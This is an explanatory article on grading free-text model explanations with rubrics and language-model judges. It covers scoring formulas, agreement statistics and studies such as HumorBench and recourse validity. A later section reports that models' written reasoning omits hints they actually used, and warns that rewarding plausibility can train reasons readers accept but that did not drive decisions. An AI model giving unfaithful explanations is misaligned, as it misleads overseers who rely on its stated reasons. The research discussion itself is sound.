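# Grading Free-Text Model Explanations with Rubrics and Language-Model Judges

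## What does it mean to grade an explanation against a rubric?

Rubric-based grading means scoring a piece of writing against an explicit list of requirements, as teachers do with essays and exam answers. Researchers now test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the same way. They ask one model to explain something and a second to grade the explanation against a rubric.

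An open-form answer is one the model writes in its own words instead of choosing from options. The judge is the language model that scores it. A rubric is a written scoring standard with one or more criteria, sometimes with levels and weights. Each criterion is a single checkable statement, such as "names the cause". Some evaluations also show the judge a reference answer, or key, which is known to be correct. The evaluator is the whole scoring arrangement, including the judge model, prompt, rubric, reference answer, scale and rule for combining marks. Scores from different evaluators are not directly comparable, even when the judge is the same.

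### From word matching to language-model judges

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer without a judge by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one, and it can grade a one-word answer by checking for an exact match. This doesn't work for explanations, because two correct explanations of the same thing seldom share even a sentence.

The older remedy was to count shared words. BLEU, a 2002 measure for machine translation, counts the short runs of words that a text shares with a reference. ROUGE, from 2004, does something similar for summaries. Suppose the reference is "Ice floats because it is less dense than water". The answer "A given volume of the solid weighs less than the same volume of the liquid" is right, but it shares only "less" and "than" with the reference. That is 2 of the answer's 15 words (its precision) and 2 of the reference's 9 (its recall). Precision and recall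 are usually combined as their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which here is 0.17. The false answer "Water floats because it is less dense than ice" has the same nine words as the reference, so its F1 score on single words is 1.00.

Published examples show the same two failures. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), "The early Polish state" scores zero on word overlap against the key "Poland", although the two mean the same thing in context. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, gives an example of each failure. ROUGE does not count "championship game" and "title game" as equivalent, and it gives credit to an answer with the wrong year because the words around the year match.

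Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *BERTScore* another weakness of BLEU that matters for explanations. BLEU compares only short runs of words, so it barely penalises an answer that swaps cause and effect by writing "B because A" instead of "A because B". BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning in its context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. On the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, it followed human ratings more closely than the older measures did. But it still measures resemblance to a reference text, so an explanation can score well and be wrong at the one point that matters.

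With language models, researchers could ask directly whether an explanation was correct. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of language models as judges. They wrote 80 two-turn questions and collected about 3,000 expert votes on which of two answers was better. They then compared the verdicts of GPT-4 and other models with these votes and with about 3,000 crowdsourced votes. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. That result made the method popular, but it is about which chatbot answers people prefer, and people can prefer an explanation that is wrong.

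Early language-model judges mostly gave one overall verdict. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) traces the move from such verdicts to explicit criteria, an idea that came from educational testing. By 2025, large benchmarks had rubrics specific to each question. HealthBench, for example, scores answers to medical queries against criteria that physicians wrote, each with its own number of points.

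### One grading call

Suppose the question is why ice floats on water, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | 3 |
| Explains the lower density by the open structure that water molecules form when they freeze | 2 |
| Says that the surrounding water pushes the ice up | 1 |

A model answers: "Water takes up more room when it freezes, because its molecules arrange themselves differently. So a block of ice weighs less than the same volume of water, and the water around it pushes it up."

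*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call. The judge reads the task, the answer and one criterion, then returns a verdict of met, unmet or cannot assess in a fixed, machine-readable format. It also gives a reason of one or two sentences that cites evidence from the answer. A person can use this reason to audit the verdict, although Rao and Callison-Burch caution that a model's stated reason is a rationalisation after the fact and does not replace human review.

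The ice answer meets the density criterion because "weighs less than the same volume" means the same thing. It also meets the criterion about the upward push. The structure criterion is harder to judge because the answer mentions a different arrangement of molecules and more room but never describes an open structure. A strict judge returns "unmet", though a lenient one could reasonably return "met".

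Grading three criteria separately takes three calls to a judge, and a panel of five judges would need fifteen. Rao and Callison-Burch accept the extra calls to keep the verdicts separate. When a judge grades all the criteria at once, a high mark on one can raise its marks on the others, which researchers call a halo effect.

*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, uses the opposite design. A single reasoning model grades each planning brief against the full rubric in one call and lists only the items that the brief fails, each with a quotation and a rationale. This is cheaper, but every unlisted item passes, so an ordinary requirement that the judge doesn't check earns the point. Autorubric instead requires the judge to return a verdict on every criterion.

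### From verdicts to a score

Most rubric evaluators turn the verdicts into a number with the same formula, which Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write out in full. Let $p_i$ be the points for criterion $i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. The ice answer meets the criteria worth 3 and 1, out of a possible 6, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the judge changes its verdict on the structure criterion, the same answer scores 6/6, or 1.00.

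One verdict can move a score further when the rubric has fewer criteria or the criterion has more weight. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test their framework, has 931 criteria, or about 14 per question. With equal weights, changing one verdict would move the score on one of those questions by about 0.07. The ice rubric is small and its middle criterion has a large weight, so changing the verdict on that criterion moves the score by 0.33.

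Many rubrics also have negative criteria, which subtract points for a specified fault. If the ice rubric also had a criterion worth −2, "claims that ice floats because of trapped air", an answer that earned the same 4 points but made this claim would score (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Negative points are not counted in the denominator, so an answer gains nothing by avoiding the fault.

An answer that makes the trapped-air claim and meets none of the other criteria scores −2/6, or −0.33, and evaluators disagree about how to treat negative scores. Autorubric raises them to zero. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps them on the grounds that a wrong answer with added fabrications misleads the reader and is worse than an unhelpful one. *MA-Bench* also keeps them, because a floor at zero would hide the behaviour that the negative items are meant to catch. A model that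 gives useless answers and one that invents facts can both average zero if negative scores are raised to zero, but their averages can differ widely if negative scores are kept.

Negative criteria are easy to mark the wrong way round. "Met" normally means that the answer did something well, but for a negative criterion it means that the answer contains the fault. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, explains this in several sentences of its judge prompt and tells the judge to ask only whether the fault is present. People make this mistake too, and *MA-Bench* had to correct the polarity of thirteen negative items before freezing the benchmark.

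Partial credit is another common variation. The judge in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, can return "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) also deducts for errors. In three of its five scoring dimensions, a criterion met counts 1, a partial answer 0.5, an omission 0 and an error −0.5. One response from the medical model Baichuan-M2-32B met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, which gave it (1 + 1.5)/7, or 35.71 points out of 100. On the ice rubric, half credit for the structure criterion would give 5/6, or 0.83. A middle level adds a score between 0.67 and 1.00, but it also adds a second boundary that the judge can get wrong.

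Autorubric lets the user choose how to count a verdict of "cannot assess", and the choice can change the score considerably. If the judge cannot assess the ice answer on the structure criterion, counting the verdict as zero gives the answer 4/6. Skipping the criterion also removes its 2 points from the denominator, so the answer gets a perfect 4/4.

Dhole and colleagues note that the formula also assumes each criterion contributes independently. An answer that claims ice is denser than water, but describes the open structure and the upward push, would get 3 of 6 points. A human teacher might well give it nothing, since the central claim is backwards. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, still uses the weighted sum and so makes the same assumption.

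### Choices in setting up the evaluator

The ice example scores one answer on its own. An evaluator can also show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Zheng and colleagues defined both methods and described their drawbacks. Comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 comparisons per question, and the number grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring each answer alone scales better, but it can miss subtle differences between answers, and the scores are likely to shift more than the comparisons do if the judge model changes. In comparisons, judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Zheng and colleagues asked the judge twice, with the order reversed, and declared a winner only when both verdicts agreed.

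Scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs can produce different rankings. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, notes that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees them side by side. Pairwise preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. For explanations, single scoring has the advantage that it can measure how much of the required content is present, while a comparison shows only which answer is better, and both may be wrong.

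A rubric can also be holistic, giving one mark to the whole answer, or analytic, scoring dimensions such as accuracy and clarity separately. Chen and colleagues add a finer level, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no statement, as in the ice example. Separate marks show where an answer lost points and, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out, which criteria judges apply unreliably. An overall mark of 7 out of 10 shows neither, though it can reflect merits that no one thought to list as criteria.

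The judge may also work with or without a reference answer. Without one, it must rely on its own knowledge. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on answers to ten mathematics questions, showing the answers to each question in two orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When they gave it a reference solution, the number fell to 3. GPT-4 could solve some of the questions when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it. The sample is tiny and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the exact figures mean little today.

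A reference answer and a rubric can also substitute for each other. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the judge reads a free-form response together with either a reference answer or a rubric and returns 0, 0.5 or 1 with a short rationale. A rubric with specific criteria serves much the same purpose as a reference answer, since a criterion such as "states that ice is less dense than liquid water" already contains the correct claim. With a criterion such as "gives the correct cause", the judge has to supply that claim.

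### Measuring agreement

Researchers test a judge on a calibration set of answers that both humans and the judge have marked. Several statistics measure how well the two sets of marks agree, and the same data can look good on one and poor on another.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) explains most of them using two obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. The same counts could also describe a human grader and a language-model judge each marking 20 answers.

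| | Human: correct | Human: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Judge rejects | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two give the same verdict, here 17 of 20, or 0.85. It is easy to understand but can be misleadingly high. If 95 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer without reading it reaches 0.95.

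Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. In the table the human accepts 45% of the answers and the judge 30%. If both handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.70, or 0.52, of the answers. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.69$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of exactly 0. For ordered marks, such as 1 to 5, weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

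Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. For "correct", the F1 score is twice the number of answers that both called correct, divided by the total number of times either did so, which gives 12/15, or 0.80. For "wrong" it is 22/25, or 0.88, so the macro-F1 is 0.84. Both verdicts count equally, however rare one is, so the judge that accepts everything gets only 0.49 on the set of 100.

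Kappa and macro-F1 treat the two graders alike. Sensitivity and specificity take the human marks as the truth and separate the judge's two kinds of error, which raw agreement (0.85) and kappa (0.69) do not distinguish. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 6 of 9, or 0.67. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 11 of 11, or 1.00. The three correct answers it rejected are false rejections, and a wrong answer it accepted would be a false acceptance. Because this judge makes only false rejections, it underrates the models it marks, especially those that are often right.

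For scores on a continuous scale, the appropriate measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from noise or bias in the marking. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, note that people often regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, though what is good enough depends on the use. They distinguish a consistency version from an absolute-agreement version. Suppose a human gives three explanations 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and the judge gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The consistency version ignores the constant gap of 0.3 and comes to 1.00, while the absolute-agreement version counts it and comes to 0.67. A judge's severity is its constant tendency to mark low or high compared with a standard. Severity doesn't affect a ranking if one judge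 marks every model equally severely, but it can greatly distort a comparison between two models scored by different judges.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. If two correct answers score 0.67 and 1.00 and two wrong ones score 0.33 and 0.83, three of the four correct-wrong pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5. AUROC is calculated without a pass mark, so it doesn't show where to set one.

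### Three sources of error

The ice answer's score of 0.67 can mislead for three reasons. First, it depends on evaluator design. A different prompt, scale, weighting or rule for combining marks would have produced a different number from the same text. Second, it depends on coverage, the share of acceptable answers that the key or rubric recognises. An explanation that says water expands on freezing, without mentioning molecules, would satisfy many readers but lose the 2 points for structure. Third, it depends on the judge's stability. A judge's self-consistency is how often it gives the same text the same mark when asked again. A judge that rejects "its molecules arrange themselves differently" today may accept it on the next run, or after its developer updates the model.

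## What is different about grading an explanation rather than a short answer?

A judge can grade a short answer such as "Paris" as right or wrong by comparing it with the key. An explanation can also be incomplete or unfaithful. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant and explains that her income is below the bank's limit. The explanation is correct if her income is below the limit. It is complete if she met the bank's other requirements. It is faithful if the model refused because of her income rather than, for example, her postcode.

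Each of these needs different evidence. To check that the explanation is correct, a judge needs the applicant's income and the bank's limit. To check that it is complete, the judge needs all of the bank's rules, because the explanation doesn't show what it leaves out. To check that it is faithful, someone has to experiment on the model, for instance by changing the postcode but not the income and seeing whether the decision changes. A judge that reads only the text can tell at most whether the explanation is plausible, meaning that it sounds like a good reason.

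### Required points in a joke

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced HumorBench, which mainly tests whether an explanation is complete. Models read descriptions and captions of about 300 cartoons and explain each joke in under 200 words. For every joke, the researchers wrote one to three "elements", criteria that any correct explanation must meet. In one cartoon, a man in a suit at a podium tells some woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." An explanation has to mention that people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and that the word has a double meaning here. Whether the joke is funny doesn't affect the grade, since readers can reasonably disagree about that.

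The judge, GPT-4o, checks one element at a time and returns a pass or a fail. It accepts paraphrases and ignores extra details, so an explanation can contain the element, add something false and still pass. Rubrics in general can miss errors that no criterion checks. To find vague elements, Narad and colleagues had the judge grade sample explanations ten times each, then rewrote or dropped the elements that too often got inconsistent verdicts. This left 499 of the original 655. The remaining elements are easier to grade consistently, though some of the discarded ones may have described the subtler jokes.

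The researchers then compared the judge's decisions with 300 human expert judgements of explanations by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge agreed with the experts 92% of the time. It accepted 14.8% of the explanations that the experts had failed and rejected 6.5% of those they had passed. Because the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate, Narad and colleagues concluded that the judge is lenient and that HumorBench scores are an upper bound on models' actual performance.

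That conclusion doesn't hold for strong models. The published rates imply that about 246 of the 300 explanations contained the element and 54 did not, so the judge made about 16 false rejections and only 8 false acceptances. It passed 238 explanations where the experts passed 246. In general, if a model's true pass rate is $p$, the judge will report

$$0.935\,p + 0.148\,(1 - p)$$

which is higher than $p$ only when $p$ is below about 0.69. OpenAI's o3 led the benchmark with 87.5% when it appeared in July 2025. If the judge's error rates were the same for o3, its true score would be about 92%. On the 100 hardest elements, where scores ran from 27% to 60%, the same rates would make the reported scores too high, by about 3 points at the top of that range and 12 at the bottom.

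The crossing point of 0.69 is uncertain because the false acceptance rate comes from only 54 explanations. The true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 27%. At 27%, the crossing point would rise to 0.80, close to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### One rubric for any explanation

HumorBench needs new criteria for every joke. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, wrote a single rubric for explanations of many kinds. It distinguishes three types, each of which includes the parts of the one before:

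| Type | Parts it must contain | Qualities it must have |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | The choice made and a reason for it | Grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
| Justification | Also evidence for the reason | Also plausible evidence |
| Argument | Also emotional appeals or qualifying words | Also a clear stance |

The judge answers yes or no for each part and each quality of an explanation instead of giving an overall verdict. An explanation is then labelled good if it has all the qualities that its type requires. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues chose this design because language models can often recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it, so an overall verdict might favour the judge's own explanations. GPT-4o, their main judge, rarely rated explanations bad, and did so about as often for its own as for those of other models.

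The researchers collected about 26,000 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions on everyday situations, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading. Seven people and six models wrote the explanations, and the researchers included explanations of wrong answers. The rubric counts evidence as plausible if it is consistent with human reasoning and understanding, but doesn't test whether the explanation is true. On average, the models chose the wrong grade for more than half of the essays, yet the evaluators found few bad explanations in any of the four tasks. So an explanation can be rated "good" on this rubric even if it defends the wrong answer.

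When model-written commentaries did fail, it was nearly always because they were not concise. One redundant sentence is enough to make a commentary bad under this rubric, but it would not affect the HumorBench judge's grade. The same explanation could therefore pass one evaluation and fail the other even if both judges graded correctly.

Checking the judges was also harder than it looked. Two human evaluators and six models graded the same 920 explanations, and the researchers measured agreement with their own formula, which gives partial credit for neighbouring types. On the individual parts and qualities, the model Command R+ agreed with the humans best, at 0.866, close to the humans' agreement with each other (0.878). But it labelled 894 of the 920 explanations as justifications, a label the two humans used 406 and 229 times. On a second measure, which penalises overuse of one label, Command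 R+ came last of the six models and GPT-4o came first.

### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

A controlled experiment also showed that an explanation can be coherent without being right. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in two versions. Both versions had the same correct answer, but one included a red herring, a passage that sounds relevant and doesn't affect the solution. Half of the prompts also asked for a complete explanation, and every model answered each version five times.

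The judge, Grok 4.3, had the correct answer and a full worked solution. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the judge gave four yes-or-no marks, and their averages changed very differently when the red herring was present.

| Mark | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer is correct | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Response contains an explanation | 0.932 | 0.924 |
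| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 0.859 | 0.846 |

The red herring lowered the marks for the answer and for the reasoning by about 13 and 12 percentage points. The marks for giving an explanation and for coherence each fell by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance. The models still wrote orderly derivations, but of wrong answers. A judge that checked only whether the conclusion followed from the steps would have missed nearly all of this decline. Comparing the steps with a reference solution revealed it, and evaluators also make this comparison when they grade mathematical proofs.

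The reasoning mark covers only the reasoning a model shows, which may differ from the reasoning it used. Models that returned a bare answer when asked for an explanation automatically failed on reasoning. GPT-5.5 often did this after generating several hundred tokens of reasoning that the judge could not see.

There is also less evidence that the reasoning mark is reliable. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with Grok 4.3 on 97.6% of 2,634 responses (kappa 0.95), but that comparison covers only the final answer. Deciding whether a number matches the key is much easier than deciding whether a derivation follows a path equivalent to the worked solution's. Akimitsu reports no human check of either mark.

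### Explanations that are true but don't help

An explanation can also be entirely true but omit something the reader needs to know. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone makes it ineligible. Gemma-4-12B was given the rules and the application, but its explanation mentioned only that the family's assets were above the limit. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will still refuse it because of the home.

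Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval. The change must leave the request itself alone, since a student who applies for a different grant hasn't overcome the first refusal. Let a reason be any smallest set of changeable facts that is enough for a refusal, given what the person is asking for. If the reasons are $R_1, \dots, R_k$ and $C$ is the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites, the explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

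$$C \cap R_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i$$

The explanation must cite at least one fact from every reason, because changing the cited facts would otherwise leave some reason intact and the refusal would stand. When the explanation meets this requirement, some change to the cited facts will undo every reason and bring approval. In the housing case the reasons are {assets} and {home}, which have no fact in common, so an explanation that cites only one of them must fail.

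This makes it possible to grade the judges without human marks. Arunkumar turned seven sets of real rules into small programs. Four control access to computer systems, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. None has more than 5,376 possible cases, so a computer can check them all and find every reason for each refusal. A language model, Qwen3-14B, was needed only to identify which facts each explanation cites. One author labelled 200 explanations by hand, and those labels led to the same verdict on recourse as Qwen3-14B's 95% of the time. Most of the errors made the explanations look better than they were.

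Twenty models then explained the refusals. When a refusal had only one reason, naming a true reason was a very good predictor of whether the explanation was recourse-valid, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the smaller open models. When a refusal had several reasons, the AUROC over all twenty models was 0.49, no better than guessing. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused again.

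Arunkumar then used three judges to rate 2,800 of these explanations from 1 to 5. Each judge received the case, the rules and the explanation, with three questions in one call: whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. The last three columns give each rating's AUROC for separating recourse-valid explanations from the others.

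| Judge | Share rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | True reasons | Would work | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The low figures for true reasons don't in themselves mean the judges made mistakes. A judge that rates the housing explanation as true is right, but this lowers the AUROC because the explanation doesn't help. A high pass rate is also to be expected, since most of the explanations did name a true reason. However, the ratings were hardly better at picking out the explanations that failed to name one, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.56. Asking whether the reason is true was also the wrong way to find advice that fails.

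Asking whether the advice would work made a large difference for GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B. They had the same evidence for every question, but only this one required them to look for rules the explanation had left out. Qwen3.8-27B still reached only 0.67 on this question, and the exact check was the only way to know which of the three judges to trust.

The high figures for overall quality partly depend on the prompt. When GPT-6 Luna rated 700 of the explanations again with one question per call, its result for whether the advice would work was still 0.97, but its result for overall quality dropped from 0.94 to 0.89. This suggests that the preceding question had led it to factor consequences into its quality ratings.

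Recourse validity is a lenient standard. An explanation meets it if any change to the cited facts would work, even one that the explanation never suggests. Arunkumar also tested the advice as written, using 13 models that addressed the person directly. Their explanations were recourse-valid in 37% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, but following the advice exactly worked in only 8% to 56%. An explanation can also be recourse-valid just because it cites every fact in the application, so the study separately reports how many of the cited facts belonged to a real reason.

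Recourse and completeness also differ, since 23% of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete. This can happen when two reasons share a fact, because changing that fact removes both. Conversely, a complete explanation is no practical help to someone refused because of a fact they can't change, such as citizenship. Arunkumar notes that judges looking directly for completeness in RGDT-Bench, another 2026 benchmark of rule-based decisions, detected incomplete justifications at close to chance.

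### Plausible and faithful explanations

In the housing case, written rules determined the decision and the model only had to explain it. When a model explains its own decision, there are no such rules to compare the explanation with, so researchers test faithfulness by experiment. One method is to add something to the input, such as a hint, that changes the model's answer, and see whether the explanation mentions it. Experiments that Arunkumar reviews found that models' written reasoning leaves out hints the models had used. An explanation that omits the hint may still give a sound and convincing argument for the answer, and a judge that doesn't know about the hint has no reason to mark it down.

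Experiments can also mislead. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's income and postcode, and either would have been enough, changing only one has no effect on the decision. A grader who tests one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered, and would fail an explanation that correctly named one of them.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left faithfulness out of their rubric because it concerns the inner workings of AI models, and they wanted criteria that apply to any explanation. They included plausibility despite earlier warnings that rewarding it could encourage deception, but limited it to the evidence that an explanation cites. Even with that limit, the risk remains, because training a model to score well on the rubric rewards it for giving reasons that readers accept, whether or not those reasons affected its decision.

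### Descriptions of a model's internals

A more direct approach is to describe what happens inside the model. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity down into many features, each active on certain text. Researchers have language models write descriptions of these features, such as "references to climate conditions", and often have another model judge the descriptions. They can give the judge evidence from inside the model, in the form of a record of the text on which each feature was active.

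*SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026) gives the judge a description of a feature and passages that activated it, and the judge answers yes or no for each passage. A second prompt marks the words on which the feature was most active, and the judge rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the passages are and how specific the description is. This prompt includes a warning to be strict about vague phrases such as "important words".

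*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) relies on less direct evidence. GPT-4.1-mini rates how similar a model's description of a feature is to a reference description from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features. If the reference is wrong, a description that repeats the error scores well. The judge is also prompted to choose 5 when it is unsure between 4 and 5, and 5 counts as a correct match, so these doubtful cases raise the score.

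Other studies compared model judges of features with people. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (January 2026) had Qwen3-235B-Thinking and three psychologists decide which of 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists judged the features independently, then discussed their disagreements until they settled them. They kept 138 features and the model kept 286, with 103 in common. The model therefore kept 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, but nearly two thirds of its selections (183) were features they had rejected. Its specificity was 0.69 and its kappa only 0.31. The researchers concluded that language models are useful assistants for this work but that precision still requires human oversight. In their final procedure, a psychologist audits the model's labels and three psychologists decide the uncertain cases.

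Sorting features into broad types went better. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (May 2026), GPT-4 assigned features to five types, such as semantic or syntactic, and two graduate students checked 500 features in each layer of the model. The kappa was 0.81 overall, but 0.58 for features that fitted none of the named types. The students moved 11% of the features GPT-4 had labeled semantic to another type.

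*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (January 2026) compared the judge's labels with calculated ones instead of human marks. The researchers classified features as semantic or not by three numerical criteria, then had Llama-3-70B-Instruct classify the same features from only the words associated with each one. The judge reliably reproduced the calculated labels. However, the sample contained only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three, so the judge wasn't tested on borderline cases, where errors are most likely. The agreement also shows only that the two methods classify features similarly, and both could be making the same mistakes.

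Graders can also test what a description is useful for. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. On auditing tasks, the explanations matched or beat the best existing methods for interpreting models. As with recourse validity, success depends on what someone can do with the explanation. But activations have no short list of rules that a computer can search, so a useful explanation may still leave out part of what the model was doing.

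## Which parts of the evaluator does the score depend on?

A score depends on the judge model, the rubric, the reference answer, the wording of the prompt and the scale. To separate their effects, researchers grade the same answers repeatedly, changing one part at a time. Several studies from 2026 did this. One found that the choice of judge model hardly matters, which seems to contradict another's finding that it matters a great deal.

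### Removing the criteria, then the answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) used 24 open-form questions from Taiwanese national examinations in eight subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol read the exam papers once and extracted each question's marking criteria and official answer, where the examiners had published them. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model reasons before it responds). These six configurations also served as judges. Each judge graded all six answer sheets, an empty sheet, and a sheet containing the official answers three times, for a total of 3,456 verdicts.

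For twelve of the questions, Lin then had the judges grade the same answers with parts of the rubric missing. Reliability is measured by the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation. The last column shows how far apart the judges scored the six models' answers, relative to the full rubric.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Reliability | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|
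| Criteria, levels and official answer | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Nothing | 0.628 | 68% |

Removing the criteria and levels changed little. Scores rose by 0.016 of full marks, and the judges disagreed slightly more on individual answers. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 0.074 of full marks and sharply reduced reliability.

The effect of removing the official answer depended on the question. A mathematics question and a civics question, which a judge can work out for itself, kept their full spread. On questions that a judge can only check against the official answer, the spread fell to between 30% and 36%. Reasoning effort had made almost no difference to the judges' marks before, but it mattered without the official answer because the judge had to rely on its own ability. GPT-5.6 Luna's marks differed from the marks given with the full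 rubric by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

This part of the experiment is small. The spread figures come from the five questions where the models' answers differed appreciably. Three of the other questions were essays with no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with nothing to grade against. A larger experiment might well find that criteria help on some kinds of question.

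Lin had no human marks, so the fall in reliability doesn't show directly that the judges became less accurate. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with human graders on a computer-vision exam with four programming questions, taken by 570 students at a Saudi university. Two human graders had marked every submission, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The researchers measured a judge's error as the average distance between its total and the mean of the two human totals.

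Gemini Flash-Lite marked 1.78 points too low on average when the prompt included the reference solution, and 3.30 points too high when it didn't. Removing the solution increased the model's average error by about 0.8 points, while removing the grading guidelines or the breakdown of scorable items changed it by at most 0.12. Lin found the same pattern, but here the model's marks are compared with human marks.

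A reference solution makes grading easier, but it can also lead a judge to reject correct answers that look different. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download), had an error of 7.49 points with the reference solution, and its error fell by 3.12 points without it. Habibullah and colleagues suggest that the model relied too heavily on the solution and marked down code that differed from it. On a second exam, removing the solution made almost no difference to the same model.

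### How much of the score comes from the judge?

Lin also split the variance in the scores into parts. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6%, and differences in the judges' severity accounted for 0.2%. The severity part is tiny because all six judges' average marks were within 0.012 of the panel's average. The remaining 4.3% was interaction, which arises when one judge scores a particular answer higher than the others do.

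Stronger judges gave similar marks to the cheaper ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each at three levels of effort, graded every sheet once. Their marks differed from the cheaper judges' consensus by 0.030 to 0.039 on average, while each cheaper judge differed from the consensus of the others by 0.023 to 0.042. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 when it wrote the answers with more effort.

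The 95.6% depends on how much the answers differ. Six models each answered 24 questions, giving 144 answers, and part of the variance between them comes from differences in question difficulty. A judge whose scores reflected only how hard each question was would still contribute to that share.

Reliability has the same weakness, and one group of questions in the study shows it clearly. Six questions came with no published rubric, and some lacked an official answer too. Reliability on these was only 0.466, compared with 0.94 or more on the rest. It would be natural to conclude that the judges disagreed more, but they disagreed about as much as usual. The average marks of the answers had a standard deviation of only 0.043. Roughly,

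$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between answers}}{\text{variance between answers} + \text{variance from judging}}$$

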